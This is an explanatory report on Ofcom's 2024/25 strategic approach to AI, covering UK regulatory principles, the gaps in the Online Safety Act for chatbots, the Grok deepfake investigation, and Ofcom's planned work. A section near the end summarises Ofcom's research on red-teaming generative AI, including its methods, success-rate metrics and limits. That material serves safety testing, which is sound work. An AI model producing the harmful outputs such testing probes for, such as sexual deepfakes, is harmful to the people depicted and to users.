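# Ofcom's Strategic Approach to AI 2024/25

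## What the government asked Ofcom to do

*Ofcom's strategic approach to AI 2024/25* is a 16-page document on how the UK's communications regulator deals with artificial intelligence. Ofcom (the Office of Communications) published it on 26 March 2024 to cover April 2024 to March 2025. It contains no new rules. Ofcom (2024) describes its existing legal powers over services that use AI, the risks it sees in them, what it has done and plans to do about those risks, and the staff it has for this work.

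In February 2024 the government wrote to thirteen regulators, including Ofcom, and asked each to explain publicly how it was applying five principles for AI that ministers had set out in 2023. Ofcom's Strategic Approach to AI 2024/25 is its response.

### Ofcom's remit

Ofcom regulates fixed and mobile telecoms, post, television and radio, on-demand services established in the UK, and video-sharing platforms. It regulates the radio spectrum too, the airwaves that phones, broadcasters and other wireless users share. The Online Safety Act 2023 added social media, search engines and similar services to its remit. Ofcom also has duties in media literacy, telecoms security and the plurality of news media.

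Ofcom's broad remit is useful for dealing with AI. Someone with a voice-cloning tool can make a fake clip for a social network, a fake interview for a radio programme or a scam phone call, and Ofcom has some authority over all three channels. But Ofcom regulates companies because of the services they provide, such as a phone network or a video platform, and using AI does not by itself change whether a company is regulated. Ofcom similarly describes its approach as focusing on the services people use rather than the technologies underneath them.

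### Why there was no AI regulator to ask

Ministers decided not to create a body dedicated to AI. They set out this decision in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

DSIT's approach began with a complaint from companies that a patchwork of existing laws already covered AI and they could not easily tell which ones applied to them. DSIT gave the example of a fictional insurer whose pricing algorithm might have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services rules all at once. DSIT decided against a single AI law with a single enforcer. It argued that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and would be slow to change as the technology changed. It also argued that a new cross-sector regulator would add to the confusion, because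 it would probably come into conflict with the existing expert regulators.

DSIT took this approach because it thought the risk from AI depends on how it is used, so the regulator who knows the use should judge the risk. The same kind of chatbot can sort customer queries for an online clothes shop or help with a medical diagnosis, and DSIT thought it made no sense to regulate the two alike. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity (a trained system can draw inferences that its programmers did not foresee) and autonomy (some systems make decisions without a human's ongoing control), rather than writing a strict legal definition.

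DSIT conceded that this arrangement had a weakness, because some risks fall between regulators and some regulators know little about AI. Its remedy was a central team inside government to watch for gaps, plus a common set of principles for every regulator to apply in its own field. It expected regulators to work out what the principles meant for the AI uses they oversee, issue guidance on how the principles fit with existing law, and write joint guidance for businesses that answer to several regulators.

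### The five principles

The principles build on an earlier set from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. DSIT defined each principle in a sentence or two and left the detail to regulators. Most of its examples came from other sectors, but there are also many in communications.

*Safety, security and robustness* means that an AI system should work reliably and securely from design to decommissioning, and that the people responsible for it should continually identify, assess and manage its risks. Under this principle, a mobile operator that builds generative AI into its network should check how the tool, including the parts its suppliers built, might fail or be attacked.

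Under *appropriate transparency and explainability*, transparency means telling the relevant people how, when and why an AI system is being used, and explainability is how far those people can understand the way it reaches its decisions. A video platform that labels AI-generated clips is being transparent. It is harder to explain why its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees) put one clip above another, and DSIT accepted that this is not always possible. The level of transparency and explainability should therefore be appropriate to the risk and to what is technically achievable.

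Under the *fairness* principle, AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. Regulators are responsible for describing what counts as fair in their sectors. Ofcom gives the example of personalised pricing, where a provider uses AI on its customer data to quote people different prices according to their characteristics.

*Accountability and governance* calls for effective oversight of how organisations supply and use AI, with clear lines of responsibility. For example, if a broadcaster airs a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, the broadcaster is responsible for it, whoever wrote the software. Ofcom had told broadcasters this in April 2023, under the existing Broadcasting Code.

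*Contestability and redress* means that people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge an AI decision or outcome that harms them or creates a material risk of harm. For example, a user might appeal when an automated moderation system wrongly deletes their video. This is arguably the weakest of the five principles, because DSIT said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so regulators had to work with the existing routes. According to the government's official consultation response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), most respondents thought those routes inadequate.

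### What legal force the principles had

DSIT issued the principles on a non-statutory basis, so no Act of Parliament obliged Ofcom to apply them, and Ofcom could act on them only through powers it held for other reasons. Some regulators were uneasy about this and told DSIT that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles.

DSIT expected to bring in a law after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", that would require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This would be weaker than a duty to follow them. A regulator would have to show that it had taken account of the principles, but it could still conclude that its sector needed no action on a particular one. DSIT also said it would drop the plan if regulators managed without it.

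The consultation drew 409 written responses. Most respondents to the question on the duty supported it, although nearly a quarter noted that regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and about a third wanted further legal measures. In February 2024 DSIT held off on introducing the duty. It said it would keep the matter under review and named the updates it was requesting from regulators as part of the evidence for its decision. Ofcom's document therefore informed the public and also served as evidence on whether regulators needed a legal duty, so a regulator that preferred to keep its discretion had some reason to write a good update.

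DSIT's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), published on 6 February 2024, showed how wide that discretion was. It describes the principles as voluntary and leaves regulators to decide how to consider them. Regulators whose approach is technology-neutral, meaning that their rules address what a service does to people whatever technology it uses, can also set aside parts of the guidance if they are satisfied that their existing rules cover AI adequately. Ofcom fits this description closely, and would itself decide whether its rules were adequate. An annex to the guidance already lists Ofcom's earlier advice to broadcasters on synthetic media (content generated wholly or partly by AI) under the principles of fairness and of accountability and governance.

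The reserve duty had still not been created by the summer of 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer called for a short law to create it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), asking for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, which would reverse the choice made in 2023. In October, the government tabled a clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). That power would be separate from a duty on regulators such as Ofcom.

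### The letter of 1 February 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked Ofcom to publish an update on its strategic approach to AI by 30 April. She made the request in a letter to Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes (Donelan, 2024, *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*). She explained that people had broadly welcomed the principles but wanted to know how regulators would apply them, so that industry could prepare, government could coordinate and civil society could look for gaps.

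The deadline was the letter's only firm requirement. The Secretary of State wrote that Ofcom, as an independent regulator, was "best placed to determine its form and substance", and the annex lists what regulators "may want to consider including". Regulators could also refer to material they had already published. Anything Ofcom left out is therefore a gap in the public record, but not a breach of the government's request.

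The annex has eight items. Donelan suggested that regulators begin by explaining how AI falls within their responsibilities, which legislation gives them their powers and why it matters for AI. They would then describe the steps they were taking to adopt the principles, with concrete examples where possible, and summarise any guidance, issued or planned, on how the principles interact with existing law and what industry should do about them. She also wanted them to describe their work to understand, assess and manage current and emerging risks, such as bias and discrimination, cyber security, privacy and misuse by bad actors. Two items covered where regulators' remits overlap and what regulators had done together about problems that cut across those remits.

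Donelan's most exacting request was about capability. She asked what each regulator could currently do about AI risks and how this compared with what it thought it needed, including, if possible, the number of people working partly or fully on AI, the budget, and the specific skills required. Finally, she asked for a plan for the next 12 months, including action on any shortfall in capability and some idea of how the regulator would prioritise its resources.

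### The document beside the letter

Ofcom published its strategic approach five weeks before the deadline, with little publicity. The law firm Wiggin complains in its briefing, *Ofcom’s 2024/25 Strategic Approach*, that Ofcom put the link on the web page for its general Plan of Work and gave the document no news item of its own.

Ofcom does not mention Donelan's letter in the document, but the structure closely follows her annex. The document has an introduction, sections on the regulation of services that use AI, work to date on AI risks, capability, cooperation with others and planned work, and an annex of projects by policy area. The table compares these with what she asked for. In the table, "fully" means only that Ofcom gave the kind of information requested.

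| Item in Donelan's annex | Place in Ofcom's document | How far Ofcom answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI within the remit, and the legal powers | Sections 1 and 2 | Partly: covers online safety, telecoms and competition powers; little on broadcasting law, nothing on postal or spectrum law |
| Steps taken on the principles | Sections 1 and 3 | Fully, with least on contestability and redress |
| Guidance on the principles | Section 3 and annex | Partly: cites guidance on existing rules, none on how the principles fit with them |
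| Work on current and emerging risks | Section 3 | Fully |
| Overlap with other regulators' remits | Sections 2 and 5 | Partly: names powers shared with the competition regulator, without mapping other overlaps |
| Joint work with other regulators | Section 5 | Fully |
| Number of staff working on AI | Section 4 | Fully |
| Budget for AI | None | Not at all |
| Skills required, and present capability against need | Section 4 | Not at all: an assurance that Ofcom keeps its expertise under review, but no comparison |
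| Plan for the next 12 months | Section 6 and annex | Fully on activities, not at all on priorities among them |

Ofcom was most open about what it was doing and least open about money and shortfalls. Post and spectrum are both within its remit and appear in the introduction, but the document lists no AI risks or planned projects specific to either. Perhaps Ofcom saw little AI risk there, which would be reasonable, but it did not say so.

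On 1 May 2024, the day after the deadline, the UK government published updates from thirteen regulators, including Ofcom, on GOV.UK in *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). The government promised there to review the updates as part of assessing whether the framework was effective.

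## How Ofcom matched the principles to its legal powers

Ofcom calls the five principles a "useful lens" for considering its own AI work and says they broadly match the thinking behind its existing regimes. It encourages companies to adopt them where possible but did not turn them into rules. The obligations it can enforce come from Acts of Parliament, licences and codes that apply to services rather than to AI itself, so Ofcom cannot take enforcement action against a company that ignores a principle but meets those obligations.

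So the principles, used as a lens, can only affect what Ofcom looks at. They could still have been useful if Ofcom had compared each one with each of its regimes, identified where the regimes fall short, and told ministers. In the document, Ofcom mostly looked for similarities instead. It promises to keep reviewing possible gaps in its powers with the government, but it does not name any.

### The powers Ofcom cited

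Ofcom begins with the Online Safety Act, which requires the services it covers to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal or harmful content, and then take proportionate measures against the risks they find. An AI recommender system may be one of those risks, while the measures may include automated moderation, which Ofcom could recommend in its Codes of Practice (its lists of measures for meeting the Act's duties). Services must also try to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which can include AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and remove it once they know about it.

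The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public page for a later case. But Ofcom could not enforce the duties it put first, those on illegal content, until they took effect in mid-March 2025, about two weeks before the end of the year its document covers.

In telecoms, Ofcom relies on two laws. The Communications Act 2003 lets it set "general conditions", which are standing rules for telecoms providers. Under these, Ofcom can instruct a provider to block numbers or services used for fraud or misuse. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 makes Ofcom responsible for ensuring that providers identify, reduce and prepare for security risks. Both powers apply whether or not AI is involved, for example in writing the malicious code used to attack a phone network.

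Ofcom also shares competition and consumer powers with the Competition and Markets Authority. Ofcom says that AI could affect competition and the fair treatment of consumers, for example through personalised pricing, but says only that it "may have powers" to investigate.

Ofcom's list of powers omits the Broadcasting Code, its rulebook for television and radio content. The Code comes up only because Ofcom includes its April 2023 note to broadcasters among its past work. The omission is odd because broadcasting law probably gives the clearest answer to who is responsible for AI content.

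### How well the principles fit

The principle of *safety, security and robustness* fits Ofcom's powers well, because the online safety and telecoms security laws also require companies to find and manage risks. DSIT wanted people to manage risk across the whole life of an AI system, including its design, but Ofcom's regimes apply only once a regulated company puts the system into a service. A developer that only sells a model to a social network has no duty of its own under these laws.

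*Accountability and governance* is probably the principle that best matches Ofcom's powers. In its draft Codes, Ofcom asked online services to name a person accountable for complying with the Act, and its note to broadcasters served a similar purpose for synthetic media.

For *transparency*, Ofcom points to services being open about their safety measures and how they make decisions. DSIT meant telling people when a service uses AI and helping them understand its decisions. The two meanings overlap, but a platform could publish a thorough account of its moderation without telling users that a clip is synthetic or why the recommender system chose it.

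The match is poor for fairness. Ofcom writes that, in the interest of fairness, users should be able to control what they see and who they interact with, whereas DSIT was concerned with discrimination, legal rights and unfair market outcomes. A moderation system that wrongly deleted posts in one dialect far more often than posts in others would discriminate against the people who write in that dialect, even if every user had excellent controls over their own feed. Ofcom's consumer powers would have been a better match, since personalised pricing is close to what DSIT had in mind.

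Ofcom's match for *contestability and redress* has a similar problem. Ofcom pairs this principle with the ability to report harmful content easily, but someone who reports a post is usually complaining about what another user did, not contesting an AI decision that affected them.

Section 21 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom's document does not cite, was a better parallel because it provides for contestability in roughly DSIT's sense. It requires user-to-user services (sites and apps where people can encounter content from other users) to run a complaints procedure and take appropriate action on complaints. Users can complain about illegal content. They can also complain if the service takes down their own post as illegal, if it suspends them because of that post, or if automated detection hides or demotes their post in a way that the terms of service do not allow.

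Section 21 is still limited because the complaint goes to the company that made the decision, and Ofcom cannot resolve individual cases. Ofcom can only use complaints to help judge whether a service is doing enough to protect its users (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Section 21 also doesn't help a phone customer who thinks an algorithm has quoted them an unfair price.

### A deepfake fraud on three channels

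Ofcom's method works best when people use AI to commit a familiar kind of wrongdoing in a new way. For example, a fraudster might make a fake video of a well-known financial journalist recommending a bogus investment.

The fraudster first posts the deepfake video on a social network. The company that runs the network is responsible, not the company that made the video tool. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) confirms that the Act treats deepfake fraud the same as fraud material made by a human, wherever the user created it. Fraud is a priority offence, so the company running the network must have assessed the risk, must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the video, and must remove it swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom can demand information from the company and fine it for failing in these duties. One video getting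 through does not prove a breach, because the test is whether the company's precautions were proportionate.

If the fraudster pays to run the video as an advert, separate duties on certain large services become relevant. Ofcom was still preparing a draft code on fraudulent advertising when it published its strategic approach for 2026/27 (Ofcom, 2026), more than two years after the 2024/25 document.

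Next, the fraudster clones the journalist's voice and starts phoning people. The responsible firm is now the telecoms provider, and under the general conditions Ofcom can instruct it to block the number. This power is easy to apply to any technology because nobody has to decide whether the voice is real. But blocking the number doesn't help people who have already answered, and the fraudster may be able to switch to another number.

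Finally, a television programme shows the video as genuine. The broadcaster is responsible under the Broadcasting Code, which bars factual programmes from materially misleading the audience and requires broadcasters to avoid treating people unfairly. Ofcom can fine the broadcaster, direct it to air a correction and, in serious cases, revoke a commercial broadcaster's licence. The journalist can also complain to Ofcom about unfair treatment and get a ruling. Ofcom could not give the journalist a ruling about the same video on the social network.

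Each of the three channels has a responsible firm, but the protection is uneven. The broadcaster is responsible for what it airs, the social network for the quality of its precautions, and the phone company, under the blocking power, for following an instruction.

### The chatbot outside the Act

Ofcom gives instructions for self-harm as an example of the risks from generative AI. The document never mentions chatbots, though they are an obvious source of such instructions.

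On 8 November 2024, Ofcom explained in an open letter to online services which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot, and people had made chatbots imitating real people and dead children, including the British teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on what the service allows people to do.

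| What the chatbot service allows | Status under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Users share the chatbot's output with other users, or talk to it in a group | User-to-user service | Assess and reduce risks; let users report content |
| Users create chatbots that other users can talk to | User-to-user service | The same, with the chatbots' output counting as user-generated content |
| The chatbot searches more than one website or database | Search service | Assess and reduce risks; let users report content |
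| The chatbot can generate pornographic material | Covered by the rules on pornography | Highly effective age checks |
| None of these | Outside the Act | None |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explicitly states the point in the last row, which the letter only implied. The Act does not regulate a chatbot that talks only to the user, does not search multiple sites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

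Even when a chatbot falls under the Act, the Act may cover only some of its answers. The duties on illegal content and on protecting children apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. A chatbot might look up one answer online and generate the next from its model alone, and the Act could cover the first but not the second. This distinction has very little to do with risk, because dangerous advice about self-harm is no safer when the chatbot gives it without searching the web.

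Chatbots are also widely used. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026) found that two thirds of adults use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. These figures cover chatbots in general, so they do not measure how many people use those outside the Act.

### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot made by the AI company xAI that people can use through its account on the social network X or as a standalone service. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using the X account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the account from making such images (Ofcom, 2026).

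Ofcom is investigating X as a social network. It is asking whether X properly assessed the risk of these images spreading, reduced that risk, and took the images down quickly. On 3 February Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. For xAI, it could only consider investigating whether the service had the age checks required for pornography. So although the same model could make the same illegal image on X and in the standalone service, Ofcom could pursue the image's spread on X but not its creation in the standalone service.

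The case was still open when Ofcom gave an update on 14 October 2026, but it now covered only X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's investigators had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts not verified as belonging to adults could reach pornography behind X's age gate. This problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped pursuing X's duties on protecting children, without making findings on them, but said it might return to them if new information emerged. It had not issued a provisional decision on the illegal content duties and aimed to give another update before the end of the year.

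X's quick changes in January suggest that an investigation can be useful long before it produces a ruling, although I would not read too much into them, since regulators elsewhere were also taking an interest. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that the regulator had not known what Grok did until it got into the investigation (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He also said that when Ofcom reaches the limits of the Act, it should ask what else it can do, which might include asking the government for more powers.

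### The powers Parliament added in 2026

In December 2025 the minister for AI and online safety was still telling Parliament that existing regulation covered AI sector by sector, though he invited lawmakers to point out gaps (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps*). After the Grok reports, the government decided to legislate. In March 2026 the House of Lords went further and backed a criminal offence of developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content. Ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

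Since 29 April 2026, section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has let the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that content is only a small part of the service, so a private chatbot qualifies. The Secretary of State could give its provider the same duties on illegal content that social networks have, and give Ofcom the power to enforce them.

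Section 248 came into force immediately, but it imposes no duties on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes the Act as only laying the groundwork, and Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) describes the new duties as unlikely before 2027. In June, Ofcom was still preparing for the regulations. The Secretary of State must report progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless ministers produce draft regulations first.

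The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 became law on the same day. It lets ministers require "specified internet services" to block or limit access by children below a chosen age, for example through daily time limits. This power, too, is in force but needs regulations before it affects any company. The government's consultation on how to use the power asked about age and time limits for chatbots, though the Act does not name them. Ministers had three months to give Parliament a timetable, which must provide for the first regulations to be put before Parliament within a further year. If they miss that date, they must explain why and then have six more months.

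Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that the power over AI services covers only illegal conduct, while a chatbot can also produce material that is dangerous but legal. The children's legislation may deal with some of this by keeping children away from a service. But even if ministers use both powers fully, neither would protect an adult who gets dangerous but legal advice from a private chatbot.

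### The argument over technology-neutral rules

The deepfake example is a good argument for technology-neutral rules. Parliament did not need to foresee voice cloning or define AI for Ofcom to be able to block a fraudster's phone number. Ofcom also argues that its approach helps innovation, because it regulates outcomes and lets companies choose their own technologies, so they can deploy AI without its approval. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons argued that bringing chatbots within the Online Safety Act would probably require tailored provisions, making an already over-prescriptive law more complex.

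The case against this approach is that new products don't always fit the types of service lawmakers had in mind. Tamsin Blow, quoted in CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025), calls chatbots an example of how hard it is for the law to keep pace with technological change. Parliament created a power to regulate chatbots in 2026, more than a year after Ofcom's letter about the deaths and imitations that had caused concern.

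I think both sides are partly right, because a rule can be neutral about technology and still cover only some services. The Online Safety Act applies to a post whether a person or a model wrote it, but only if another user can see it. That condition made sense for social networks, where harm spreads from user to user, but it leaves out the private chatbot. A law that required every internet service to manage the risk of illegal content would have been just as neutral and would have covered the chatbot, but it would also have regulated a vast number of other services.

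Parliament defined "AI service" by its technology and left the details to ministers. This should let the government respond faster next time, but it also lets ministers amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act for these purposes. They are expressly barred from changing the definition of "harm". A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers in this way.

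## The risks Ofcom named and the work it planned and did

In the 2024/25 document, Ofcom names three AI risks that cut across the industries it regulates: synthetic media, personalisation, and security and resilience. It then lists 21 pieces of work for the year.

### The three risks

Ofcom gives the most attention to synthetic media. People can use generative AI to make child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and non-consensual pornography, write more convincing disinformation, and tailor scams to individual victims. This harms the people in the content and those who see or believe it. Ofcom also worries that users will find it harder to tell what is real.

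Ofcom names several risks from personalisation. In the worst cases, a recommender system can amplify illegal or harmful content. It can also strengthen echo chambers and make British and public service programmes, including news, harder to find. Ofcom includes personalised pricing among these risks, and adds that people can't make informed choices about content or services if they don't know how AI is shaping what they are offered.

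Generative AI could threaten security and resilience by helping attackers write more virulent malware, find weak points in networks or get instructions for breaking into them. It could also cause an outage by accident, if many applications come to rely on a poorly developed model with inefficient code and use up too much energy or bandwidth.

Ofcom grouped the risks by their effect on consumers rather than by industry, so that it could deal more efficiently with harms that reach people through several channels.

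This works well for synthetic media but less well for personalisation. A self-harm video in a teenager's feed and an unfairly expensive phone contract share little except the technique behind them, and they need different remedies. Ofcom also seems to have stopped considering pricing. It cites only one past work on the subject, a discussion paper from August 2020, and none of the 21 planned items mentions it. In its 2025/26 edition, Ofcom (2025) says the same three risks are still the most relevant, but its description of personalisation no longer includes pricing.

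### The 21 planned items

Ofcom organised the work by policy area, so it is hard to trace a planned item back to the risk it addresses.

The four online safety items are the most concrete. Ofcom planned to consult on measures for its Codes of Practice and on guidance about its information-gathering powers, which it can use to ask companies about their algorithms. It also planned to research red teaming, tools for detecting synthetic media, and automated content classifiers. Separate research would cover the use of generative AI in content moderation and ways to keep children away from AI-generated pornography.

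Ofcom planned five pieces of work on broadcasting. It would issue guidance on AI "as needed and appropriate", ask broadcasters how generative AI might cut their production costs, and consider how recommender systems might affect media plurality and how easily people find public service programmes. It also wanted to understand whether AI could speed up the decline in broadcast viewing, and to cover AI in its review of public service media (the BBC and other broadcasters with public service obligations).

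Five of the seven telecoms items are monitoring tasks, covering fraud, cyber security risks in the supply chain, the use of AI against those risks, technical standards, and telecoms markets. The other two are to flag security concerns to government, companies or the police, and to investigate security breaches and identify whether AI had facilitated them. The five crosscutting items mostly involve following developments and talking to other bodies, along with building Ofcom's skills.

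By a generous count, six of the 21 items would produce something an outsider could check: the four in online safety, any guidance to broadcasters, and the public service media review. The investigations of security breaches would also produce findings, but Ofcom didn't promise to publish them. None of the items has a deadline or a target.

Monitoring is reasonable when a regulator doesn't yet know how serious a problem is. But the public would see much the same result whether Ofcom did it very well or hardly at all.

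The annex has no row for spectrum or post, although both are in Ofcom's remit. Ofcom added them in the 2025/26 edition.

### Plan and delivery

The table compares the plan with Ofcom's account in the 2025/26 edition and with what it published.

| Planned for 2024/25 | What Ofcom reported or published | Delivered? |
|---|---|---|
| **Online safety:** consult on Codes of Practice measures | Illegal content codes in December 2024, children's codes in April 2025 | Yes, with the children's codes just after the year ended |
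| Research red teaming, detection tools and classifiers | Two discussion papers in July 2024; research on using AI to identify terrorist content | Yes |
| Research generative AI for moderation, and ways to keep children from AI pornography | Says it investigated moderation; published a statement on age checks that covers AI pornography | Mostly; it lists no paper on moderation |
| Consult on information-gathering guidance | Not mentioned | Unclear |
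| **Broadcasting:** guidance on AI, as needed | None listed | No, but the promise was conditional |
| Examine AI's implications for public service media and news | Findings in the public service media review | Yes |
| Study production costs and the decline in viewing | Asked broadcasters how they use AI; lists no finding on viewing | Partly |
| **Telecoms:** monitor AI-related fraud and scams | Nothing specific to scam calls | Unclear |
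| Monitor cyber security risks and defences | Talked to providers about their systems and suppliers | Yes, without published findings |
| Flag security concerns and investigate breaches | No cases or totals | Unclear |
| Monitor standards and markets | Worked with three standards bodies; lists no market findings | Partly |
| **Crosscutting:** forums, government, horizon scanning, skills | Joint events, research partnerships and internal trials | Yes, as activity |

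Ofcom presents its account as a set of examples, so it may have done planned work that the account omits. The information-gathering guidance is also missing from the 2025/26 plan, possibly because Ofcom had finished it. The scam monitoring and the breach investigations both reappear in that plan, but without any findings from the first year.

### What Ofcom learned about red teaming

Red teaming means attacking an AI model with prompts to see whether it will produce harmful content, so that its owner can add safeguards. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) is a discussion paper on how this works and what it requires. Its researchers interviewed experts, talked to firms experienced in the method, reviewed the literature and took part in real exercises.

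A team first chooses and defines a harm. It then writes prompts, enters them into the model, counts the harmful responses and acts on the results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produce the specified harm. For example, if 300 out of 10,000 prompts got a chatbot to promote eating disorders, the rate would be 3%. Ofcom warns that results from different exercises are hard to compare because each team writes its own prompts. A low rate might mean that the model is safe, or that the prompts weren't inventive enough to expose the harm.

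To estimate the cost of such testing, Ofcom imagined a large social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot and tests it for eating disorder content. Its team writes some prompts by hand and uses a language model to expand them to 10,000, and automated classifiers check the chatbot's answers. Ofcom estimated that this would take 12 people a total of 143 working days. The estimate leaves out computing, which Ofcom expected to be a minor cost for most services, and the cost of fixing any problems the team finds. A small company could run a much smaller exercise.

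The method has serious limits. Human reviewers miss things, and one interviewee said they often reach saturation after 20 hours. Classifiers can be worse. An earlier Ofcom study found one popular tool misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. Video and audio take longer to check than text. Testers also can't legally try to make a model produce child sexual abuse material, because making it is a crime. Thorn, a safety technology firm, suggests testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children, since a model that can do both could presumably combine them.

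Experts told Ofcom that some firms don't fix the weaknesses they find because they are eager to launch. Ofcom set out ten good practices, including setting a threshold for an unsafe result, testing again after every major change, and being prepared to cancel a release.

The paper was not formal guidance, and Ofcom could not yet say whether it would recommend red teaming to regulated services. Later in the year, Ofcom's draft guidance on the safety of women and girls online recommended red teaming as good practice against sexual deepfakes.

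### What Ofcom learned about deepfakes

On the same day, 23 July 2024, Ofcom published a companion paper, *Deepfake Defences*, based on expert interviews, a literature review and a poll. The paper divides deepfakes into those that demean, defraud or disinform. A deepfake can do more than one of these. For example, a fake sexual video of a journalist demeans her and may also discourage other women from critical reporting.

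Ofcom identified four kinds of response:

- **Prevention:** developers can remove harmful material from training data and block certain prompts and outputs, although clumsy filters would also block political satire.
- **Embedding:** developers and platforms can attach watermarks, labels or data about a file's origin, which bad actors may be able to strip out.
- **Detection:** platforms can look for signs of fakery, for example with classifiers trained on known deepfakes.
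- **Enforcement:** platforms can set rules on synthetic content, and remove the content and accounts that break them.

The most useful response depends on the harm. A label could warn someone about a fake investment advert, but it does very little for a woman in a fake sexual video, which can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Prevention matters much more for her, but it is largely up to the developers of AI models, who mostly fall outside the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom could only urge them to act.

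Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) looked more closely at watermarks, labels and similar measures. Ofcom's technical staff tested common watermarking schemes and found that people could remove watermarks from images to some extent. According to Ofcom research reported by IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation, 85% of adults supported labels but only 34% had ever seen one. Ofcom says its deepfake research directly informed its draft code on fraudulent advertising, so the work has had some influence on policy, though slowly.

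### From research to recommended measures

The Codes of Practice were the most important output of the year. Ofcom submitted the illegal content codes to the government on 16 December 2024. One measure addresses personalisation by recommending that certain services collect safety metrics when they test their recommender systems. A platform that tests whether a new ranking method makes people watch for longer should therefore also check whether the method exposes them to more illegal content.

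The children's codes go further, recommending that services design their recommender systems to filter harmful content out of children's feeds and let children give negative feedback on what they see. All these measures apply whether or not the recommender system uses AI.

Ofcom turned to hash matching to address sexual deepfakes. Software converts an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abusive images, so a platform can stop copies from spreading. In its plan for 2025/26, Ofcom promised to propose using this method against intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. It submitted amended codes to the government on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft amended Illegal Content Codes of Practice*. In September, about two and a half years after naming the risk, Ofcom (2026) warned technology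 firms that they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes in place.

Hash matching can help a victim whose image is already in the database. It can't recognise a deepfake that someone generated a minute ago.

### Broadcasting, telecoms and spectrum

For the public service media review, Ofcom asked broadcasters and news providers how they were using AI in their newsrooms. It concluded that AI could lead social media users to see "hyper-personalised" news and a narrower range of views and topics. Ofcom left an update on the risks and opportunities for the review's second phase.

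Ofcom lists no new AI guidance to broadcasters for 2024/25. Perhaps its 2023 note on synthetic media was enough. It promised further guidance "as necessary" in 2025/26, but its 2026/27 plan has no such promise. By then Ofcom was doing research with studios and production companies. It found that uncertainty about copyright, skills gaps, fear for their reputation and technical limitations were holding back their use of AI. It also noted that synthetic media is difficult to catch during live programmes.

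The telecoms record is thinner. The three entries on security and resilience in Ofcom's 2025/26 account repeat the previous year's almost word for word, with "continued" added to two of them. Ofcom may have learned a great deal from the conversations they describe, some of it too sensitive to publish, but it could have said how many security breaches it examined and whether AI played a part in any of them.

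The risk has grown. In the 2026/27 edition, Ofcom cites the government's AI Security Institute, which found that AI models could complete only apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023, but by 2025 could complete tasks that typically require ten years of experience. After Anthropic's preview of its Claude Mythos model caused widespread concern in 2026, Ofcom wrote to communications providers about the implications for their security. It was also studying how AI affects telecoms customers, including whether AI makes them more likely to be defrauded, and planned to publish the results in the second half of the year.

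Ofcom's spectrum work is about using AI rather than guarding against it. The only item for 2025/26 was research on machine learning models that predict how radio waves travel, which could make spectrum planning faster and more accurate. In 2026/27 Ofcom added a project to organise its licence data for AI systems and a trial of machine learning to assess how heavily people use certain frequencies. The postal item in both years was to keep monitoring how the sector could use AI more.

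### Whether harm fell

Ofcom completed much of its online safety plan, but this doesn't show that people were safer. The illegal content duties had only just come into force at the end of the year, so the plan could hardly have reduced exposure to harm by then.

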